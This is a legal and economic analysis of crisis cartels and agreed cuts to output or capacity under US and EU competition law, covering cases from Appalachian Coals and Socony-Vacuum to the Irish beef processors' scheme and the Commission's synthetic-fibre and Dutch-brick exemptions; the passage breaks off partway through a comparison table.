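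The U.S. Supreme Court didn't need this rule to decide the case, because the government already had to prove that prices had risen in the Midwest in order to prosecute in Wisconsin. But the rule in the footnote would have made most of the evidence in the coal case irrelevant, since the freight rates, the idle mines and the powerful buyers were all evidence that the 137 producers couldn't control the market price.

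### The defence, premise by premise

Both sets of defendants relied on roughly this argument:

1. Competition in the industry has become destructive.
2. The agreement only removes the destructive part and restores fair conditions.
3. An agreement that does only this is reasonable, and therefore lawful.

In 1933 the Court accepted the first premise on abundant evidence, and the second as a prediction about a plan that hadn't started. It accepted the third only because the producers had no power to fix market prices, and it said expressly that the industry's distress would not excuse an undue restraint. In 1940 it described the oil glut at length and did not dispute the distress. But it held that a jury need not consider whether the programme had restored fair conditions, because the third premise is false for any agreement that fixes prices.

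Justice Owen Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before condemned an agreement solely because it raised prices, and that these companies had remained free to compete on price. The majority replied that the Court had refused since at least 1927, in *Trenton Potteries*, to ask whether fixed prices were reasonable. Roberts thought that case was different because the pottery makers had agreed on their selling prices. He had less of an answer to the practical problem that a court hearing a distress defence would depend heavily on the owners' accounts, which, as in the earlier example of two plants, can't show whether an agreement helps the public.

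Neither case tested the best economic argument for a crisis cartel, which is that it closes surplus plants sooner. The coal plan closed no mines. The oil programme gave small refiners a steady buyer, which may have been desirable while they were losing money to illegal competitors, but if anything it helped them stay open.

### What is left of Appalachian Coals

Douglas distinguished the 1933 case without overruling it. The Supreme Court said the only essential similarity between the two cases was that both industries faced practices they considered harmful. In its view, the oil companies had intentionally raised market prices, while any effect of the coal plan on prices was incidental and, since the plan had not begun, conjectural. Roberts replied that the coal plan had also been meant to put a floor under the market, and he considered the 1933 case controlling. Hughes, who had written the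 coal opinion, took no part in the decision.

Roberts was right that the two schemes had similar aims, and the majority's distinction between them is hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion. Douglas defined price fixing broadly enough to cover any agreement, by whatever means, on the prices competitors will charge. A common agent that sets prices for 137 competitors would seem to fit that definition. The coal plan's late start doesn't justify the distinction either, because under footnote 59 the agreement alone is the offence.

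The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Appalachian Coals*, but later courts have generally treated it as a product of the Depression and have not revived distress as a defence to price fixing. The case's more durable idea is that a joint selling agency may deserve a full inquiry when it does something useful besides setting prices. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Court refused to apply the per se rule to organisations that sold licences for the work of thousands of composers at a common price. A single licence covering all that music was a product no composer could have sold alone.

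## Agreed output limits in United States law today

Five years after *Broadcast Music*, the Supreme Court considered an agreed limit on output. The members of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had restricted how many college football games appeared on television, and no team could appear more than six times in two years. When a group of colleges with major football programmes got a better offer from the network NBC, the NCAA threatened penalties in football and other sports for any college that accepted.

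In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, as price fixing is. That is still the rule. The Court didn't apply it to the NCAA because colleges can't offer a football season without agreeing with their rivals on the rules of the game and on who may play. Instead, it used the rule of reason and considered the NCAA's justifications.

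The NCAA still lost. The trial court had found that the networks paid large fees because the NCAA limited the number of televised games, so each broadcast did not have to compete with other college games. The fees also had little to do with what viewers wanted. On one weekend in 1981, ABC showed Oklahoma against Southern California on more than 200 stations and The Citadel against Appalachian State on four, yet each team received the same amount.

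The NCAA said its limits protected ticket sales and kept teams evenly matched. The trial court found that the evidence didn't support the claim about tickets. The appeals court thought the argument about even matches amounted to saying that competition would destroy the market, roughly what the coal and oil companies had said in the 1930s. The NCAA also claimed to have no market power, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It added that a naked restriction on price or output needs a competitive justification even without a detailed study of the market, so defendants who escape the per se rule can still lose quickly.

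### What takes an agreement out of the per se class

An output limit can escape the per se rule if the parties couldn't offer their product at all without some cooperation, but not just because their industry is unusual. The Court wrote in the NCAA case that agreed limits on price and output are generally suspect enough to condemn without looking into an industry's special characteristics. It gave no weight to the NCAA's nonprofit status and said that good motives don't save an anticompetitive practice.

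Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule when they can't tell what an agreement will do. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reserved the rule in *In re Processed Egg Products* (2020) for types of restraint that courts know well and can confidently expect to fail the rule of reason in almost every case. This is hard to reconcile with the NCAA case, in which the Supreme Court said that inexperience with a particular arrangement is generally no reason to exempt an output limit from the per se rule. The two positions are consistent only if a judge first decides whether an agreement really is an output limit, and that step largely decided the egg cases described below.

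The parties' relationships can matter too. In 2023 the same appeals court approved applying the rule of reason to an alleged price-fixing conspiracy involving a mushroom cooperative. Shearman & Sterling's *Third Circuit Says Rule Of Reason Applies To Price-Fixing Conspiracies* explains that some of the defendants were one another's suppliers or customers as well as competitors.

Finally, Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers form cooperatives that process and sell their products together and set a common price. Farmers have often tried to stretch this exemption to cover limits on production, which helps explain why so many of the closest modern equivalents of a crisis cartel come from farming.

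### Paying farmers to give up their herds

Between 2003 and 2010, American dairy cooperatives paid farmers to stop producing milk and sent their cows to slaughter. The National Milk Producers Federation ran the programme, called Cooperatives Working Together, because milk supplies were growing and prices were falling. It invited farmers to submit bids to sell their herds, according to The Bullvine, a dairy publication. Other farmers funded the purchases by paying a set amount per hundredweight (100 pounds) of milk, according to the complaint described in Legal Reader's *National Milk Producers Federation Class Action Lawsuit Settlement Pending* (2016).

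In the earlier deal between two plant owners, each could exaggerate how long they would hold out. Bidding can fix this weakness, because a farmer who asks for too much may lose the buyout to a neighbour. If the programme takes the lowest bids, it buys out the farmers most willing to leave. Keeping milk production down afterwards is harder, because the farmers who stay can buy more cows.

According to PYMNTS's *US Dairy Producers Pay $52 Million for Price Fixing*, the buyers' lawyers said the programme killed more than 500,000 cows and that the defendants produced almost 70% of the country's milk. The national herd was then about nine million. Consumers sued in California in 2011, in *Edwards v. National Milk Producers Federation*, and the defendants settled for $52 million. They later paid $220 million to companies that had bought butter and cheese directly from the cooperatives.

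No court decided whether the programme was legal. The federation's president complained, in Food Engineering's *Butter and cheese class action lawsuit settled*, that the programme had been well publicised and that two Secretaries of Agriculture had praised it. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had also cited support from officials, which hadn't helped them. The settlements don't prove that the programme broke the law, since defendants facing triple damages may pay a lot to avoid even a modest chance of losing. But the programme still cost its organisers and the cooperatives $272 million, even though the organisers had acted openly and with political support.

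### Steel mills and shale wells

The dairy cooperatives never hid their agreement. When companies deny having one, buyers have to prove it, which is hard in a slump because each company has its own reasons to cut production.

In 2008 Standard Iron Works, a steel buyer, sued ArcelorMittal and seven other steel producers, alleging that they had coordinated production cuts between 2005 and 2007 to keep prices up. The alleged agreement restricted output but left capacity in place, because steelmakers can idle a furnace and restart it later. A federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the case in 2009. The producers denied the claims but eventually settled for well over $100 million in total, so no jury decided whether they had agreed to cut production.

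Eight large American shale-oil producers now face similar claims. The buyers say the companies conspired to hold back production and so raised the price of crude oil, gasoline and other fuels. A shale well's output drops steeply after its first months, so a producer can cut output just by drilling fewer new wells. On 31 August 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia in New Mexico largely refused to dismiss the lawsuits. Berger Montague's *In re Shale Oil Antitrust Litigation*, a page by one of the law firms leading the case for consumers, reports that 49 of 54 claims survived at least in part. The companies deny wrongdoing, and Garcia dismissed some claims under state law, as PYMNTS reported. The case is still pending, and nobody has yet proved an agreement. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

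In the passage quoted in MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026), Garcia relied on the companies' "reduced relative output" together with allegations about market structure, communications and common ownership. The word "relative" matters because companies can restrict output even while it grows, by agreeing to grow more slowly than each would have chosen alone. Buyers then have to show how much the companies would have produced without the agreement.

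A different group of consumers lost a lawsuit over the 2020 cuts in oil production. According to Insurance Journal's *Big Oil Companies Defeat Consumer Lawsuit Over Production, Prices* (2024), a federal appeals court said that judges shouldn't second-guess the White House's foreign policy, and that the pandemic was an "obvious alternative explanation" for the cuts. A slump can therefore help companies argue that they never agreed to cut output, though it doesn't excuse an agreement if they made one.

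### More room for hens

The egg cases are harder because the producers gave a reason for their programme that was unrelated to prices. Their trade group, United Egg Producers, ran a certification programme that required more cage space for each hen and banned "backfilling", or replacing caged hens that had died. A producer could use the group's label only if all its eggs met the standard, so it couldn't keep some of its henhouses crowded.

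The producers described this as an animal welfare measure, but the buyers said it was a disguised way to shrink the supply of eggs. The buyers also objected to the trade group's recommendations that producers slaughter hens earlier, hatch fewer chicks, and make hens moult early, which stops them laying eggs during the moult. Finally, the buyers objected to producers' exports of eggs at below-market prices, which they said were meant to raise prices at home.

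A henhouse with 6 million square inches of cage floor holds 120,000 hens at 50 square inches each, or 100,000 at 60. Even if the extra room leads each hen to lay 5% more eggs, the house produces 12.5% fewer. But the owner can restore the old output by adding about 14% more cage space. The rule lowers output at first and raises the cost of producing eggs, but it doesn't cap how many anyone can sell. A standard genuinely meant to protect hens would do the same, so the effect on supply isn't enough to establish what the producers intended.

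Rose Acre Farms, the only producer left in the main case by the appeal, said animal-welfare scientists had developed the programme. According to Winston & Strawn's *Conspiracy claims against egg producers laid to rest by jury*, the defendants also argued that retailers had insisted on the standards, that the national flock had kept growing since 2002, and that egg prices had fallen to historic lows in 2006 and 2007.

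**Why the courts used the rule of reason.** The buyers wanted the trial judge in Philadelphia, Gene Pratter, to treat all three measures as one conspiracy to reduce supply and to condemn it per se. She thought this would let plaintiffs avoid the rule of reason in most cases just by describing what the defendants did as a single conspiracy. She looked at the certification programme separately and applied the rule of reason to it, for these reasons:

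- The producers had made no express agreement to restrain supply.
- The programme didn't limit how many hens a producer could own or how many eggs it could produce.
- More space and less disease might make each hen more productive.
- The supply of eggs had gone up during the period, so the buyers needed an economic analysis to show that it would otherwise have grown faster.

Neither side then asked her to rule on the early slaughter or the exports, so in 2018 the jury judged all three measures under the rule of reason. It found that they formed a single conspiracy to reduce supply and that Rose Acre had taken part. But it also found that the conspiracy did not unreasonably restrain supply, so Rose Acre won.

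The buyers argued that a conspiracy to reduce supply is exactly what the per se rule forbids. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2020 and upheld the verdict. The court contrasted naked price fixing with practices that have "far less certain motives and far more complicated economic consequences", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Egg Price-Fixing Conspiracy Claims Rejected by Appeals Court* (2020).

The law professor Peter Carstensen criticised the decision in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs* (2023), which describes the egg producers' agreement as a conspiracy to limit production. One part of the court's reasoning looks weak. According to EI's *Appeals Court Upholds Defense Verdict in Eggs Class Action*, the court called the jury's finding of reasonableness "a good indicator" that the buyers were wrong to demand per se liability. But if the per se rule applied, the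 jury should never have considered whether the conspiracy was reasonable. The rule of reason suits the certification programme on its own better than it suits the early slaughter, for which Rose Acre could point to no welfare purpose. Rose Acre answered that the slaughter and moulting measures were only recommendations, and that early moulting might increase a hen's output later.

A group of supermarkets, including Kroger and Safeway, brought their own case. The jury found no conspiracy after what the Third Circuit called "a very brief deliberation", and the court again upheld the use of the rule of reason.

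Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé did better in Illinois, where the judge also applied the rule of reason to each restraint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023) records a unanimous November 2023 verdict for the buyers. Just Food reported that the jury found the conspiracy had injured them between October 2004 and December 2008, but not between 2009 and 2012. The jury awarded $17.7 million, and the judgment after trebling was $53.3 million, according to Law360's *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. et al v. United Egg Producers, Inc*. The buyers in the main Philadelphia case had wanted more than $1 billion before trebling, according to Porter Wright, the law firm that defended Rose Acre.

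The Illinois judge refused to overturn the verdict in 2024, and the producers then asked for judgment in their favour or a new trial. MLex's *Cal-Maine says US DOJ settlement doesn't justify lifting stay* (2026) reports that the buyers were still asking him for an update on those requests in July 2026, so an appeals court has probably not yet reviewed the verdict.

Three juries considered much the same conduct under the same legal test. One found no conspiracy, one found a lawful conspiracy, and one found an unlawful one. If producers who want to adopt a similar standard avoid the per se rule, they can expect a full trial but can't predict the verdict.

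### Limits on herds, land and plant

The Sherman Act has no separate rule for agreements about inputs. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* never told the small refiners to produce less, but the Supreme Court still condemned their programme because its purpose was to raise prices. An agreement to limit the number of cows or furnaces is therefore not automatically lawful just because everyone remains free to sell whatever milk or steel they have.

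A limit on inputs is easier to defend when producers can work around it. A farmer who agrees to plant fewer acres can plant the best land and use more fertiliser. An egg producer who agrees to larger cages can build another henhouse. These workarounds make the limit's effect on output less certain, which gives defendants a better argument for the rule of reason. A farmer who sells the whole herd and stops producing milk has no workaround, so the dairy programme looks much more like a direct agreement on output.

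Buyers can also reduce the supply of an input by agreeing to pay less for it. Colleges in the NCAA capped what they gave student athletes, which reduced the amount of labour athletes supplied. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court approved applying the rule of reason and upheld an injunction against some of those caps.

The Capper-Volstead Act, which gives farmers their antitrust exemption, probably doesn't cover limits on planting. In 2011 a federal judge in Idaho considered an alleged agreement among potato growers to plant fewer acres, and wrote that the Act protects joint marketing but not agreed cuts in acreage. He reasoned that if a cooperative raises its prices, farmers' freedom to grow more is one of the main protections buyers have. He wrote this early in the case, which later settled, so his opinion carries less weight than an appeals court ruling would.

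Mushroom growers went further and took whole farms out of production. Their cooperative bought farms and resold them with deed restrictions that barred mushroom growing. The restrictions kept capacity from returning on those sites, whereas farmers had been able to add capacity later under the dairy programme. The Justice Department sued in 2004, and the cooperative agreed to remove the restrictions. The mushroom, dairy and steel cases all ended without a trial, so none produced a final ruling on a plain agreement among competitors to retire capacity. The rule stated in the NCAA case suggests that a court would condemn such an agreement per se, unless the parties could show that they needed the closures to offer a product together.

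## Restriction by object: the Irish beef case

Unlike the American courts in the mushroom and dairy cases, the EU's highest court ruled on an agreement to retire capacity, in 2008. The facts were unusually clear because the Irish beef processors who made the agreement had put its terms in a standard contract and shown that contract to the competition authority.

### Too many slaughterhouses

Irish processors buy cattle from farmers, slaughter and debone them, and sell about 90% of the beef abroad. During the court case, 22 processors owned 32 working plants and handled about 1.6 million animals a year, according to The Cattle Site's *European Court to Examine Beef Producers in Ireland*.

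Verica Trstenjak was the Advocate General in the case, an officer of the Court who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide. *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008) gives two main causes of the surplus. Owners had received heavy support to build and upgrade plants, whether or not there was demand for the beef. They had also needed room for a large seasonal peak, which shrank once farmers spread cattle breeding more evenly over the year. Capacity then exceeded even the peak volume by about 32%.

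In 1998 the consultants McKinsey studied the industry for the Irish government and the processors. They recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the firms that stayed compensating those that left. They estimated that this would save the industry 18 million Irish pounds (about €23 million), and that related measures would save another 14 million. Serious losses were forecast, but surplus capacity had not yet affected the processors significantly. The consultants didn't expect the market to remove it soon.

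A task force set up by the agriculture minister agreed with McKinsey in 1999. It wanted the industry to finance the buyouts itself, taking account of regional balance and competition for cattle, according to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1999). It also recommended significant public funding for a wider development programme.

Ten processors with about 93% of the market then formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in May 2002. They planned to remove about 25% of the industry's capacity within 12 months by closing plants that killed 420,000 cattle a year. They told the Irish Competition Authority about the plan within two weeks, and in September one member, Barry Brothers, signed a contract to leave the industry. The authority replied in June 2003 that the scheme was illegal and asked the High Court to stop it. The processors didn't carry out the scheme while the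 case continued.

### The contract

The contract divided the processors into stayers and goers, the firms that would remain and pay and the firms that would close and be paid. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2008) and Trstenjak's opinion describe these terms:

- **Payment.** BIDS would pay each goer an agreed sum in stages, using loans from the stayers. The stayers would then pay BIDS a levy on every animal they slaughtered, and BIDS would use the money to repay the loans.
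- **Plants and equipment.** A goer had to leave the industry entirely, so it couldn't close its worst plant and keep its best. It could sell its slaughtering equipment outside the island of Ireland, or to stayers for use as backup or spare parts.
- **Land.** Nobody could process beef on the site for five years.
- **Non-compete clause.** The goer could not process cattle anywhere on the island for two years.

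The stayers remained formally free to set their own prices, produce as much as they liked and add capacity.

The stayers were paying for closures that would last, and the limits on plants and land protected those closures. Without the limits, a goer could take the money and reopen, or sell its slaughterhouse to a newcomer for much less than a new one would cost. But the limits also kept out firms that had never joined BIDS.

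### How the levy discouraged growth

A stayer paid €2 for each animal up to its usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. If it usually killed 50,000 cattle a year and now killed 60,000, it would owe:

50,000 × €2 = €100,000

10,000 × €11 = €110,000

Total = €210,000

The firm has grown by 20%, but its levy has more than doubled. Suppose it earns €8 on each additional animal before the levy. Up to 50,000 animals, it keeps €6 on each one after the levy. Beyond 50,000 it loses €3 on each one, so it stops there even if it has ample spare capacity.

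The higher rate also protected a growing processor's rivals. As Trstenjak pointed out, a stayer above its usual volume paid €9 more in levy per animal than a stayer still below its own. If the growing firm could process an animal for €5 less than its rival, it would still be €4 more expensive after the levy. A less efficient processor could therefore keep its traditional market share.

Trstenjak described the threshold as a processor's average share of the cattle killed over the three years before the scheme, whereas the Court described it as a volume. The difference matters when the market shrinks. If the threshold is a share and the national kill falls by 10%, the threshold in the example falls to 45,000, and a firm that still kills 50,000 owes €145,000 instead of €100,000.

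BIDS argued that the €11 rate was just the price of taking over the goers' customers. That makes some sense, because a stayer that picked up more of the goers' business gained more from the closures. But the scheme was supposed to save money by filling the remaining plants. If the stayers divided the goers' 420,000 cattle in proportion to their size, each would grow by roughly a third and pay the higher rate on all of that growth. A fixed payment based on past volumes could have raised the same money without making each additional animal more expensive.

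### The High Court sides with the processors

At first instance, Justice Liam McKechnie of the High Court dismissed the authority's claim after an 11-day hearing (*Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another (Case C-209/07)*, 2006). He found that the scheme didn't fix prices, share out customers or limit output, and that its object was therefore not to restrict competition.

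He also found no restrictive effect. He thought cutting capacity could harm competition only if it caused a shortage that raised prices. Ireland's beef production was more likely to fall than rise, so he expected the remaining plants to handle all of it. Large customers could bargain hard, and imports already supplied a quarter of the beef eaten in Ireland. A newcomer could still buy a plant from a stayer or from a processor outside BIDS. The judge thought most of the industry was "in survival mode", according to The Irish Times' *Competition Authority loses beef processors' challenge*. The state agency Enterprise Ireland welcomed his decision, as Farmers Weekly reported in *Irish meat processing industry faces cuts*.

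It isn't clear how much spare capacity the scheme would have left. If the plants could handle 132 animals for every 100 that arrived at the peak, cutting that capacity by a quarter would leave room for only 99. The European Court of Justice, however, wrote that the scheme would remove almost 75% of the excess, which would leave room for about 108. McKechnie held that the authority hadn't proved a shortage was likely. But Japan's cement ministry had better data and still nearly cut too much capacity.

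Even McKechnie, who found no restriction and so had nothing to exempt, wouldn't have granted an exemption. He accepted that the scheme would save money, but BIDS hadn't shown that consumers would get a fair share of the savings.

### Why good intentions didn't help

The authority appealed to the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice in 2007 whether such a scheme restricted competition by object. In its question, the Irish court took many of the processors' factual claims as given, including that the surplus was real and that the market was unlikely to remove it soon.

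BIDS wanted the Court to reserve the "restriction by object" category for agreements so obviously harmful that they need no economic analysis, such as price fixing. It said its aim was to make the industry more competitive, not to harm consumers. It also argued that "limiting production" means limiting a market's total output, and that the stayers could meet all the demand after the goers left.

The European Court of Justice rejected this in November 2008. It held that even if the processors only wanted to remedy a crisis and did not intend to restrict competition, this was "irrelevant" to whether the prohibition applied. An agreement can have a restrictive object while also pursuing legitimate aims, and the court did not limit this principle to the aim of rescuing an industry. The processors could raise such aims only when asking for an exemption under what is now Article 101(3).

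This makes more sense if "object" means what an agreement is designed to do, rather than why the parties wanted it. The processors may well have wanted to save their industry, but their contract was designed to get competitors to leave. The Court held that this conflicted "patently" with the principle that each firm must decide its own policy on the market.

The judges noted that without the scheme the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or by merging. In *Appalachian Coals*, Chief Justice Hughes had counted the possibility of a merger in the producers' favour, but the European judges treated merging as one of the alternatives the processors were trying to avoid. The European judges' view is easier to defend where an authority can review mergers before they happen, as it can in Europe.

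The judges then found further restrictions by object in the contract's details. The €11 levy was likely to lead some stayers to freeze their production, and the limits on closed plants were meant to keep newcomers out. These limits and the non-compete clause were temporary, but that did not change the finding. At most, their duration could count towards an exemption.

### Does closing surplus plants restrict competition?

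The Court said little about why removing unused capacity harms anyone if output stays the same. Trstenjak, who called the scheme the "buying off" of competition, gave a fuller answer. A processor with a half-empty plant spreads its fixed costs over few animals, so it has a strong incentive to cut prices to win more business. Closing surplus plants weakens that incentive even if the industry produces as much beef as before.

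She also imagined a market with a large surplus and two suppliers, one of which agrees with the other to stop producing. If the remaining supplier can meet all the demand, total output need not fall, so on BIDS's argument the agreement would have no restrictive object, even though it would create a monopoly. This is the agreement between two plant owners described earlier, from the buyers' point of view.

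Her example is less convincing for a market with several sellers and strong outside competition. BIDS pointed out that up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland and that four large retailers dominated buying within the country. Irish processors might have had little power to raise the price of beef abroad. Farmers selling cattle were more exposed, because each closure could leave them with one buyer fewer. The authority had also alleged harm in the cattle market, and the High Court found that it hadn't proved any, but after the European ruling the authority no longer had to prove harm.

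Trstenjak also objected to how the departing firms would be chosen. Competition usually keeps the more efficient processors in business, but under the scheme the processors would agree among themselves which firms stayed. Because any firm that left had to leave completely, a firm with one good plant and one bad plant couldn't close just the bad one.

She gave little weight to the government's role. The government had helped pay for the McKinsey study, and the minister's task force had urged the industry to act on it, but nobody had compelled the processors to sign. Unlike the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, the Irish processors asked the authority before they acted, and the authority sued to stop the scheme rather than to punish them.

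### How far the ruling reaches

The Court's answer covers agreements with "features such as those" in the BIDS contract, which leaves some doubt about whether a scheme without the levy or the limits on land would be treated the same way. But the judges had already condemned the plan to pay competitors to leave the market before they turned to those terms, so removing the terms would probably not have saved the plan.

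The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements among competitors to restrict capacity or production are hard-core restrictions. Svetlicinii (2008), in *ECJ's Ruling in Beef Industry Case*, concluded more broadly that restrictions by object are not limited to the examples listed in the treaty. Both readings fit the judgment. The judges did not decide whether closing plants counts as "limiting production", because they didn't think an agreement had to match one of the examples.

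### The exemption nobody decided

The case went back to Ireland, where both sides accepted that only the exemption remained in dispute. In November 2009, the Supreme Court sent that question to the High Court for a fuller analysis (*Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another (Case C-209/07)*, 2009).

Justice Nicholas Kearns was fairly sympathetic to the processors. He thought their open dealings with the authority made the scheme very different from more objectionable cartels. He said they wouldn't have to prove exactly how much consumers would benefit, and that if cutting capacity was a valid objective, restrictive clauses might be indispensable to it. Justice Nial Fennelly agreed to send the case back but stressed that the High Court should start afresh. He wrote that the clauses had to be indispensable to the benefits that could justify an exemption, as the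 Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) explains.

The two approaches could lead to different results. A five-year ban on using a site may be indispensable to keeping a plant closed. It is much harder to show that beef would cost more to process without the ban.

The processors also needed newer evidence to defend BIDS. In the authority's view, the scheme had to meet all four conditions when the processors were ready to carry it out, and by then the McKinsey study was more than ten years old. To estimate the savings, a court would need to know which firms were leaving, what their output cost to produce, and which remaining firms would replace it.

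The European Commission sent the High Court written observations on how to apply the exemption. In January 2011, BIDS withdrew its claim before the court had ruled. It also agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), a case summary from the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), which replaced the authority. The agreement therefore remained illegal, but no court finally decided whether it deserved an exemption.

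### Have later rulings narrowed the judgment?

The European Court of Justice has since become more cautious about finding restrictions by object. *Cartes Bancaires* (2014) concerned fees that a French bank-card group had planned for members that issued many cards but signed up few shops to accept them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, had treated the fees as a restriction by object and compared them with the beef levy. The Court of Justice disagreed, saying that the category must be interpreted restrictively and covers only agreements that are sufficiently harmful by their nature.

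That conflicts more with the broad approach in Trstenjak's opinion than with the beef judgment. The judges distinguished the beef scheme because it was meant to change the structure of the market by encouraging competitors to withdraw, and nobody had shown that the card fees had that aim. When the General Court reconsidered the card case in 2016, it still found that the fees restricted competition, but by effect rather than by object.

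In *Generics (UK)* (2020), the Court considered payments from a drug company to rivals that agreed to delay selling cheaper versions of its medicine. It held that such an agreement is a restriction by object if only the parties' interest in not competing can explain the payment. The parties can point to benefits for competition at this first stage, but these must be proven and large enough to create reasonable doubt that the agreement is sufficiently harmful. Lower processing costs alone would probably not meet that test, because they benefit the producers first.

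These rulings make it easier for firms to argue that an unfamiliar agreement needs a study of its effects, but they offer little help to firms that together hold 93% of a market and pay some of the group to close.

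## European exemptions for structural overcapacity: synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks

The Irish beef processors gave up before a court decided whether their plan deserved an exemption, but they had some reason to hope for one, because the European Commission had exempted industry-wide closure plans for synthetic fibres in 1984 and for Dutch bricks in 1994. The Irish Supreme Court's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009) cites both decisions.

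### The policy of the early 1980s

After the second oil shock, several European industries had too much plant, and Kokkoris notes that stronger international competition then caused some of them to use even less of it. The Commission said in its annual reports on competition policy that it might exempt an industry-wide agreement if the firms did nothing except cut capacity together, but that it would not exempt an agreement on prices or on quotas for current output.

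Under the definition in the report for 1982, quoted by Van de Walle de Ghelcke, overcapacity is structural only if all the firms concerned have, over a prolonged period, used much less of their capacity, produced less and made substantial operating losses. The available information must also show no sign of lasting improvement in the medium term.

Owners can produce a gloomy forecast more easily than years of losses, so requiring both makes a false claim harder. The Irish processors might have failed this test, because their serious losses were only forecast. But an industry that correctly foresees a permanent surplus has to lose money for years before it can seek an exemption.

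The Commission also wanted a detailed, binding programme of closures and no new capacity while the agreement ran. Without these terms, a firm could wait for its rivals to close plants and then build one of its own.

In its report for 1993, cited by Vitzilaiou, the Commission explained why buyers might benefit from agreed capacity cuts. Overcapacity can push prices down, which helps buyers at first, but it can also leave firms unable to pay for investment and research. But more profitable producers won't necessarily spend the extra profit on research.

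The British chemical company ICI joined the fibre agreement that the Commission exempted. It also belonged to a secret cartel in polypropylene, a plastic, whose members set target prices and sales quotas, and the Commission fined it for this in 1986. ICI argued that its industry's poor finances should reduce the fine. In a passage that Vitzilaiou quotes, the General Court rejected this argument in 1992 because "as a general rule cartels come into being when a sector encounters problems", which means almost every cartel could claim the same reduction.

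### Synthetic fibres

European producers of fibres such as polyester and nylon first agreed to cut capacity in 1978. One British MP called this the Commission's own proposal for a cartel. *Synthetic fibres cartel proposal*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives the reply that the Commission had not yet asked the Council of Ministers to endorse the arrangement. The Commission was divided. Its industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, had encouraged the producers, but the competition side objected, mainly because the agreement divided deliveries among the producers as well as cutting capacity. By March 1980, another MP was calling the arrangements illegal (Hansard 1980).

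The producers tried again in 1982 with an agreement limited to capacity. Ten major ones signed it, including ICI, Hoechst, Rhône-Poulenc and Montefibre. They promised to cut about 480,000 tonnes of capacity by mid-1986, the industry minister John MacGregor told Parliament (Hansard, *Synthetic fibres agreement*).

Each producer agreed to make a share of the cut and to add no capacity while the agreement ran. The producers also exchanged information about their progress, and a producer that failed to make its cuts faced a penalty. These terms help prevent a war of attrition, because an owner will close a plant more readily if it can check that its rivals are closing theirs and if a rival that breaks its promise is penalised.

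The exchange of information carried a risk, since a producer that knows its rivals' capacity knows the most they can sell. If they are all running near full capacity, it can raise its price without losing many customers. The Commission accepted the exchange because it helped carry out the closures, and the producers still decided their own prices and sales.

The Commission granted the exemption on 4 July 1984, when the cuts were well under way. It was also trying to stop governments from paying to replace the lost capacity. It had introduced rules against state aid for new fibre capacity in 1977 and extended them in 1979, 1981 and 1983. The European Commission (1984) describes a case in which the British government had already paid £931,400 towards an investment of about £4.9 million. After a trade association complained, the Commission reminded the government of the rules and then opened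 a formal procedure.

Two weeks after the fibre exemption, the European Commission refused to let Ireland subsidise a polyester plant, partly because other producers were making great efforts to reduce capacity. A subsidised plant could have filled the gap in the market that their cuts had just opened.

### Dutch bricks

The Dutch brick makers, who worked through a foundation called Stichting Baksteen, also faced falling demand. They planned to close brickworks and share the cost through a common fund. Their original plan also included production quotas, which they dropped because the Commission wouldn't accept them. The Commission exempted the rest of the plan on 29 April 1994.

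Quotas would have harmed buyers and weakened the case for closing plants. In the earlier example, ten plants can each make 100,000 tonnes a year, but buyers want only 700,000. After three close, the other seven can fill every order by running at full capacity. If a quota limits each of the seven to 90,000 tonnes, buyers get only 630,000 and pay more. The seven plants also still run below capacity, so the owners don't get the full saving from closing the other three.

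Jobs also mattered to the Commission at the time. Karel Van Miert, the competition commissioner, wrote in his introduction to its *European Community competition policy* (1995) that the objectives for 1994 were consumer protection on the one hand, and employment and competitiveness on the other.

### How the two plans met the four conditions

The Commission reasoned in much the same way in both decisions. The barristers Brian Kennelly and Tom Coates summarise how it assessed efficiency, consumers and indispensability in *Crisis cartels: relying on Article 101(3) in a pandemic*.

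The Commission found that the closures would make the industries more efficient, because companies would no longer pay for plant they barely used and would lose no output. It also counted a social benefit, because an orderly plan made it easier to retrain or redeploy workers who lost their jobs.

None of the four conditions mentions employment. Wardhaugh discusses whether other parts of the European treaties, including the aims of full employment and social progress, could affect how authorities treat agreed capacity cuts. The Commission's 2004 general guidelines allow other treaty goals to count only so far as they fit under one of the four conditions. Savings on retraining from a planned closure might still qualify, but saving jobs for its own sake probably wouldn't.

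The Commission expected buyers to gain from a healthier industry with more competition and more specialised producers, but Kennelly and Coates note that it reached this view without much analysis. It isn't obvious why closing plants should increase competition. Closures could do so if several firms would otherwise fail and leave one or two dominating the market, but someone would have to show that this was likely.

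The Commission considered the agreements indispensable because market forces hadn't removed the surplus and because the firms had agreed only on capacity. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a market that hasn't removed a surplus after five years may still do so in the sixth, in which case the agreement only brings the cuts forward.

Finally, the Commission thought enough competition would remain. The producers could still compete on price and sales, and they faced rivals outside the agreements, including imports. Fibre producers also had to compete with natural fibres such as cotton.

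### The beef plan beside the two exemptions

| | Synthetic fibres, exempted 1984 | Dutch bricks, exempted 1994 | Irish beef, never exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural overcapacity | The Commission accepted it | The Commission accepted it | The Irish court's question assumed it; serious losses were only a forecast |
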